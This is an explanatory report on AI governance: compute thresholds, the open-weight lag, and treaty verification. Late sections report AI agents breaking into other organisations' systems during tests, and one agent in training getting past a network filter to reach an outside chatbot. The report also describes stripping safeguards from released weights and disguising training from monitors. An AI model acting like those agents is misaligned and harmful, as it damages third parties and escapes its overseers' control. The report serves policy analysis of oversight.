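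They also discuss exceptions. Leaders lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Leaders can protect their advantage by keeping their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, published the details of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Some dangerous tools may never need much compute. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not cover a biological tool trained with that little compute.

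### How the answer changes with the efficiency estimate

The threefold rate is a round figure near the middle of the published estimates. Pilz and colleagues cite two analyses of image classifiers, one by Hernandez and Brown and a later one by Erdil and Besiroglu. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate for language models, using models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The table applies each rate to a training run that needs 10^26 operations today.

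| Estimate | Time for the requirement to halve | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | About 15 months | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 9 months | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Threefold a year | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 |

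The highest and lowest results differ about thirtyfold. This matters for the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At the two slowest rates, the later training run would still exceed that threshold, while at the others a developer could reproduce the capability without crossing it.

Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that the main innovations since 2012 had made small models less than a hundred times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of about 22,000 times for the whole field. They traced much of the difference to methods that help more as models grow, especially the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

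Estimates for individual models provide a rough check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scored 126. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10^24 and scored 133. If the computation needed to reach a given score fell threefold a year, matching GPT-4 would by then have taken about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3 used slightly more than that but scored higher, so the actual improvement was probably a little faster.

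A more extreme comparison is between Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released the following January. The two have almost the same score, but Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, nearly ninety times fewer. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the model's training may have been inefficient. Later developers can also train a model on the answers of an earlier one, a method called distillation. This saves compute even if algorithms have not improved, but it works only if somebody else has already built the better model.

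### How far open-weight models lag

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 are open-weight models. Epoch AI measured how far such models lagged behind closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent leading model that was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

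Other general measures give similar results. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimated a delay of 4.4 months in September 2026. Mozilla compared models by the length of task, in human working time, that each can complete in half of its attempts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between an open-weight release and the first public closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release in December.

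A model's delay is shortest on the day it is released and grows until a better open-weight model replaces it. By 3 December, 29 days after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and no better open-weight model had replaced it. Epoch AI's daily average includes these waiting periods, which is one reason to expect that average to be longer than Raschka's release-day figure for the best models.

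All these estimates may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. The post adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside services that may degrade their performance. Closed developers keep some of their best models to themselves, so their full lead can't be measured from public information.

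### The lag in cyberattacks

A general score may be a poor measure of a specific danger, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on skills an attacker would need to break into computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

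AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second was a simulated network in which the model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network represented a company with about 20 computers, and AISI estimated that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older.

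The simulated networks had no defenders, so success in them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also used few networks and did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. More importantly, two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with intelligence agencies that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be restricted to well-meaning users. AISI's results suggest that this conclusion was premature for the strongest abilities.

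Later tests did not show the delay shrinking further. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In a joint test by Britain and the United States, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

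When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus Research estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about 5.7 months on cyber tasks, and found that the length of task the leading models could complete had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). At that rate, the best open models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

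### The price of a fixed capability, and where it can run

The cost of using a capability has fallen even faster than the cost of creating it. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions was falling by a factor of about 40 a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

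AISI's cyber tests offer a more recent comparison. A long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. V4-Pro also performed worse on this test, so its cost is not directly comparable. The comparison is fairer on short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, which cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro.

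These are prices for renting a model that runs in a data centre. Someone who wants to escape all outside supervision has to run the model on their own machine, which becomes possible later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. The largest open models are far too big for such hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it has at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

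So a capability may spread in two steps, first to companies that can afford a cluster of chips, after several months, and then to individuals at home, after perhaps a year. For dangerous capabilities, nobody has measured the second step as carefully as AISI measured the first.

### Counting models above a threshold

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 models, from 12 developers, that had probably taken more than 10^25 operations to train. The first was GPT-4, in 2023. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that there would be between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, the threshold in California's law on advanced models.

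These counts overstate how many parties an agreement would need, because one developer can make several models. Only 12 developers made the 30 models of 2025. The counts also leave out capable models that were trained with less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 each took fewer than 6 × 10^24 operations to train, so none would have crossed the European threshold. All three score far higher than GPT-4, which crossed it.

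Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. About 14 to 16 models a year would meet it between 2025 and 2028, with little growth. Such a threshold keeps the number of regulated developers small, but it stops covering each capability as the frontier advances. To keep covering the same capability, a threshold would have to fall at about the rates in the table above, and it would cover a growing number of developers. Under either rule, regulators would need a way to check how many operations a developer had used.

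### Evidence that the frontier stays concentrated

The performance effect implies that only a few developers should lead at any time, which has been true so far. In October 2026, three American companies had the top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place and that Google was the closest to the lead it had been since February.

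The facilities are also becoming harder to match. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months. If this continued for three years, the largest site would be about 35 times as powerful as today's. In 2025, Pilz, Heim and two other researchers surveyed about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019. These shares are approximate because the survey covered only a small part of the world's total.

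The supply chain is even narrower. Nvidia designs most of the chips for training advanced models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. The United States has used this concentration to restrict sales to China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes reports that the developer of the GLM models delayed releases after the United States tightened the rules on renting chips elsewhere in Asia. American companies have also made distillation harder. Together, these changes could reportedly widen the gap between Chinese and Western models to nine months.

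The nine-month figure is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's short delay in November is evidence against it. However, the size of the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading closed model depends on the test. They scored 337 and 368 on Raschka's index, but 47 and 65 on another index that recently added tests on which Chinese models do badly. DeepSeek is also moving to chips made by Huawei, and if that succeeds, the American choke point will matter less.

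A few companies own most of the compute and reach new capabilities first, but open models follow after a short lag because others can reproduce those capabilities with far less compute. Compute is therefore most effective as a choke point at the frontier, and becomes less effective for each capability as it ages.

### Why releasing weights cannot be undone

A company that keeps a model on its own computers controls access to it, so the company can watch how people use the model, block a dangerous request, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or switch the model off. Once the company publishes the weights, other people can copy them to machines it cannot monitor and pass those copies on. AISI points out that users can also remove safeguards from the model itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often undo this easily with further training.

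If a company finds that a model it has released for download is dangerous, it can delete its own copy and publish a safer version, but copies that others have downloaded will still work. The same is true of PGP, the encryption program, except that a large model needs expensive hardware to run. For some time after a release, governments could therefore still act through the companies that rent out this hardware. This will become less effective as chips get cheaper and smaller models match the abilities of large ones.

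The decision to release a model is thus the opposite of what Collingridge called corrigible, because the company can never withdraw the model afterwards. This does not show that every release is a mistake, since AISI lists real benefits, including private use, independent safety research and freedom from a supplier that might change or withdraw the product. But evidence about a model's dangers is most useful before the release, while the company can still choose to withhold the model or release it later.

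### Who would have to take part in an agreement

Emery-Xu and colleagues identify four potentially viable arrangements for governing advanced AI with military uses, which need the cooperation of very different groups. The table shows who would seem to have to take part in each, given the measurements above.

| Arrangement | Whose cooperation it needs | How spread affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | States that have the capability, their suppliers, and states that agree to go without | One release of weights can defeat it |
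| Verified limits | Every state that could exceed the limit, including the great powers | Cheaper training adds states and sites to inspect |
| International monopoly | States with leading developers, which hand over their most advanced work | Cheaper training makes a rival project easier |
| Dominance by one power | Nobody outside that power | Rivals close behind may deny it a decisive lead |

Non-proliferation, combined with rules on acceptable use, is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent, the nuclear regime. The states that have the technology keep it and agree not to pass it on. At present this would depend mostly on the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are, and on the few countries in the chip supply chain. But an AI developer can give every country a capability by publishing a file, which is not possible with nuclear weapons. The states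 with the capability would therefore have to stop all their developers from releasing it, and the chance that at least one releases it rises with the number of developers. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that such a regime might work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons.

Verified limits would restrict what everyone may build, and either the states themselves or an international body would check compliance. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the great powers would accept this. The IAEA's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and cyber weapons lose their value once an inspector has listed them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

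Under an international monopoly, a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Monitoring could be less invasive than under verified limits, probably because inspectors would only need to check whether a large project existed outside the monopoly, not judge what it was for. But states would give up some sovereignty. The leading companies and their governments would lose the most, so they would be the hardest to persuade.

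One power might achieve dominance without any agreement, through economies of scale, a lead that keeps growing, or a temporary advantage that it uses to make its dominance permanent. The measured lags suggest that no country has that kind of lead in published models, although a few months could be enough if a new capability were decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues see particular ethical problems with dominance and note that a future leader might not show the restraint the United States showed when it alone had nuclear weapons. They think it is too soon to say which of the three cooperative arrangements is most feasible.

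### New frontier models and capabilities already released

A rule about new frontier models can begin with the few companies able to train them. It might require tests before training continues or before anyone releases the weights. These companies are well known and two governments have authority over most of them, so the rule needs few participants. The number of participants is harder to keep small if the rule is meant to last. Pilz and colleagues think that a pause on dangerous development is likely to work only while few actors have the capability, and that a longer pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

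The open-weight lag may be a misleading guide to how long a pause could last. The four-month figure measures how far followers trail leaders who are still advancing and whose models they can imitate. If the leaders stopped, followers might catch up in about four months and then overtake them, or they might slow down because they had no new models to distil. No measurement distinguishes between these possibilities, because the leaders have never stopped for long enough.

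Once a capability is in released models, no agreement among developers can take the copies back. Governments can still control access to the other things people need to do harm with a model. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders. These measures would need the participation of equipment makers and DNA suppliers, who may have nothing to do with AI.

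Many cyberattacks need no such physical input, so the main remedy is to repair vulnerable systems sooner. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Software companies could deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Defenders can also use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

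The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models, but apparently not of open ones. These reviews cover the newest capabilities while a company still controls them. Review before release matters most for open models, however, because their developers cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

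## Monitoring and stopping AI development at each stage

A government can review or stop AI work before release only if it knows about the work, and how visible the work is to outsiders depends on what the developers are doing. A researcher who tests a new algorithm on a few chips leaves almost no trace, while the largest training runs need as much electricity as a small city. The table divides AI development into four stages.

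| Stage | Visible traces | Who could stop it | What monitors would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on a few chips | Papers, job moves, what colleagues know | Employers, funders and governments | Small teams that do not publish |
| Large training run | Chips, buildings, electricity use | The developer, the data centre's owner and governments | Runs at small hidden sites, or runs disguised as permitted work |
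| Use inside a company or as a service | Company records, and damage to outsiders | The company, or a government with authority over it | Misbehaviour that neither the company nor a victim notices |
| Public weights | The release itself, and rented hardware | The developer before release, hardware owners afterwards | Copies on private machines |

Most proposals focus on large training runs, because no other stage needs so much expensive equipment in one place. But limits on training do not restrict models that already exist, and they become less effective as researchers find cheaper ways to train.

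### Research on a few chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for controlling AI research. Scher and colleagues, who work at the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states, and each of the two would have a veto over its main decisions. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

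They dislike restricting research but think a limit on computation would fail without such restrictions, because one discovery can change how much computation everybody needs. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training across scattered sites, new ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs, since a data centre with efficient chips uses less power and is easier to hide. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. A technical body would sort the restricted topics into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must prevent.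 Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

Scher and colleagues would start detecting forbidden research by monitoring the people who can do it. They estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff and think that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Inspectors would also check the code of permitted medium-sized training runs against a list of approved techniques, because an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

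Whistleblowing works better against large projects than small ones. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 2% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of exposure within a year is then 87% for a project with 100 members and about 10% for one with five. Scher and colleagues also expect intelligence agencies to notice large efforts but concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape attention. If such a group could make real progress, the relevant population would grow beyond 5,000 people. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

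Some of the draft's safeguards could also make detection harder. A researcher's home state could sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but its presence would discourage researchers from revealing a state project. Both the United States and China would have to agree to an inspection of a suspicious site, so either could refuse an inspection of its own territory. A ban on publishing would remove the easiest way to follow the field, as happened when American physicists stopped publishing papers on fission.

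### Checking the size of a training run

A compute threshold limits the number of operations in a training run. That number is

C = n × s × u × t

where n is the number of chips, s is how many operations each can do per second at full speed, u is the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and t is the running time. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. A thousand of them running at half speed for 30 days can do about 2.6 × 10^24. They might have spent the month training a model, or they might have spent it answering users' questions. Counting chips therefore tells an inspector how much training was possible, but not how much took place.

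Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with plants that can make either fuel or bomb material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how they handle it. States declare their nuclear material and where it is. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the plants and keep them under surveillance. They depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared plants.

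Baker compared treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties between the two superpowers, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. That record may look better than it is because it covers only known cheating. An older system that concentrated on declared plants repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker concluded that checks on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear ones, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would need to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments would need to set up a limited system that they could expand later.

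For AI, the first step would be an inventory of chips. Governments could require owners to declare their chips, then check the declarations against manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can spot large data centres by their size, heat and power lines, and inspectors can then visit and count the chips.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes three methods that need no changes to the chips. Devices that both sides have examined could record a random sample of the data passing between parts of a cluster. Sensors could measure the chips' power use. Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on trusted chips, to see whether they get roughly the same results.

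Rerunning a small sample of the declared work could be an effective way to catch false reports. Suppose the owner of 10,000 chips misreports 5% of their work. That is equivalent to the work of 500 chips, enough for a run of 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks. If rerunning a misreported piece reliably exposes it, 60 random reruns have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the method does not cover chips the owner has not declared.

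Inspectors might also learn to recognise training from power use and network traffic alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving them temporary access to the code at some sites, so that they can match these measurements to known activities and train a program to classify activity elsewhere. However, another country may use different chips and models, which could cause the program to misclassify its activity. The country could also slow its training until the measurements look like ordinary use. This might double the time or the number of chips needed, but a government determined to cheat might well accept that.

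### Thresholds and deadlines in the draft agreement

The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so it would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would be at the site, and both would have to approve the run in writing.

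Scher and colleagues propose that anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. They also propose dates for registering clusters of each size. The table lists these dates alongside the power that the chips alone would draw, at 700 watts each.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Power draw | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When authorities would have registered it |
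|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls just before a cluster could complete a forbidden run. But a cluster of 9,000 chips would also have until day 10, and it could complete such a run in about 31 hours. The schedule also conflicts with the main text of the draft, which requires states to find and register every covered cluster within 120 days.

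Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips. An AI treaty could therefore fail in the same way as the older nuclear inspection system, which checked declared sites reliably but others poorly.

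The draft describes a gradual path to these rules. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and share limited data. Next, they would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of data centres every year and notify each other of large training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. This resembles the history of nuclear verification, in which Baker found that every strong system followed a weaker one. The AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 is at most an early step on this path.

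### Designs and tested parts

Most of the evidence that such a system could work comes from other fields.

| Method | What people have done with it | What remains unproven for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, cameras and seals | The IAEA uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals | Whether they can show what a chip is computing |
| Satellite images | Public images show the power lines of large factories | Finding sites with 1,000 chips or fewer |
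| Rerunning declared work | Researchers have proposed methods since 2021 | Whether rival states would accept the access it needs |
| Recognising training from power and network use | Researchers proposed a design in 2025 | Whether it works against deliberate disguise |
| Limiting what inspectors learn | Researchers have reduced leaks in six small tasks | Whether it works for a whole system against a hostile state |
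| Controls built into chips | A 2024 estimate gave two to five years of development | Whether they resist tampering by a state |

The methods with long track records can show that equipment is where its owner says it is, but most of those that would distinguish AI training from other computing work are still only designs. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on built-in controls since the 2024 estimate, so one of Baker's two preparations was progressing slowly.

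The MIRI draft has a fallback that needs little new technology. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. Inspectors can check whether chips are off far more easily than what running chips are doing, but the owner would lose all legitimate use of them, so states would probably resist. A less restrictive option is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, training a model needs much faster connections than running one, so the owner could still run existing models but not train large new ones.

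### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Inspections can expose secrets as well as cheating, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control generally. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that AI makes this trade-off worse. He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it, without limiting what they build. Both might agree if each feared a surprise more than it valued secrecy. A state that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to join.

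Even reports that contain only totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, if an analyst combined them with power data, satellite images and hiring records. Better AI tools make cheating easier to detect, but they also make this kind of inference easier, and the other side can store data now and analyse it when the tools improve.

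Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying hands over less data, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A technically better monitor can therefore reduce the chance of agreement.

His main historical example is the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but instruments could not settle whether three inspections were enough. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

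The example shows that governments decide how much doubt is acceptable. It gives less support to Daley's stronger claim, because the difficulty in 1963 came from poor monitoring, and better seismology would have reduced the need for on-site inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a new monitoring tool makes agreement less likely only if it increases the monitor's potential gain from spying by more than the value of the improved detection. Daley gives reasons why AI might have this effect but no measurements. His argument seems strongest for data centres that handle both military and commercial work.

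Daley proposes three remedies. The first is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring system to reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. Second, experts whom both sides trust would test possible ways of cheating in advance and publish how uncertain the results are, but not instructions for cheating. That would make it harder for politicians to present every imaginable trick as proof that checking is hopeless. The third is joint testing before governments commit themselves to positions. Scientists from several countries spent two decades on such tests before the nuclear test ban of 1996, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. He expects these measures to slow the loop, not to end it.

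Daley also requires detection to come early, because finding a forbidden run after someone has copied the model gives no warning. Early detection is easier at the frontier than near the MIRI limit because frontier runs take longer. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in three hours, but it would need about 58 days to reach the 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

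### Efficient algorithms and computation at the time of use

A fixed training threshold limits capability less and less as algorithms improve. If their efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in about a week, and the MIRI draft would not require anyone to report it.

The draft's technical body could lower the thresholds on its own authority for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. But lower thresholds would require finding smaller clusters, which are the ones intelligence agencies miss. This is why Scher and colleagues want to stop research on efficiency. Their limit on training, the easiest stage to monitor, would therefore last only if their ban on research, the hardest stage to monitor, also worked.

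Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it do more computation when someone uses it. "Reasoning" models do this by working through a problem at length before they answer. Daley points out that such a model can gain new abilities without a new training run. Slow cables would not prevent this, because they are meant to allow ordinary use.

Scher and colleagues admit that it is much harder to check that existing models are not being used for dangerous work, such as AI research, than to check that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. That judgement already looks out of date, because in September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic made these estimates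 with its own models, so they are uncertain, but if the rise was large, a treaty would now have to cover use as well as training.

The objection is stronger against a permanent limit than against a temporary one. The largest training runs still need many chips and take weeks, so a rule requiring notice of them would cover most new frontier models for now. Daley defends a training threshold on these grounds, as a warning sign that governments will have to replace as the technology changes.

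### Models inside their companies

After training a model, a developer may use it internally for months before selling access to it. During that time, the evidence of what the model does is in the company's own records. The company can switch the model off at once, but outsiders may not learn of a problem until it harms them, and the events of 2026 show that the company may not learn of it any sooner.

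Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's computers during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report and Fortune's coverage. Although OpenAI had all the records, it took a week after the attack to identify its own agents as the likely source.

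Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests went back to April, so the public learned of some break-ins up to three months after they happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that other admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general claims, though no court has yet ruled on this, that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

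Both companies then stopped some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This form of training rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*. In September, an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that involve tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

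Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its models and resumed them by the end of August, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). Anthropic wrote in a post on 31 August that it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These pauses show that a developer can stop a training run quickly when it wants to, but they are weak evidence that anyone else could make it stop. Each company chose what to pause and when to restart, and the public relied on its announcements. The pauses were also short and followed embarrassing failures, so they give little indication of whether a company would give up a profitable model over a danger that had not yet caused harm.

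### Evaluators inside the companies

One response is to let outsiders work inside the companies. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Earlier evaluators had mostly tested models from outside or made short visits. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack at first had two days at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, though it considered their judgement much worse than a human researcher's.

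Outside review had proved useful before these promises. In early 2026, four companies gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research. METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's case, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too crude, which a reader without inside access could hardly have judged.

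Companies and evaluators then argued over who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. A commercially valuable fact may also be the one a reader needs to judge a risk, which is Daley's problem on a smaller scale.

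Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. On 15 October Anthropic also let in six METR employees, on stronger terms. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have roughly the same access to internal tools as the staff who assess its models' risks. They are not allowed to see customer data, legal advice or, in most cases, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions and can remove passages only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

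In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

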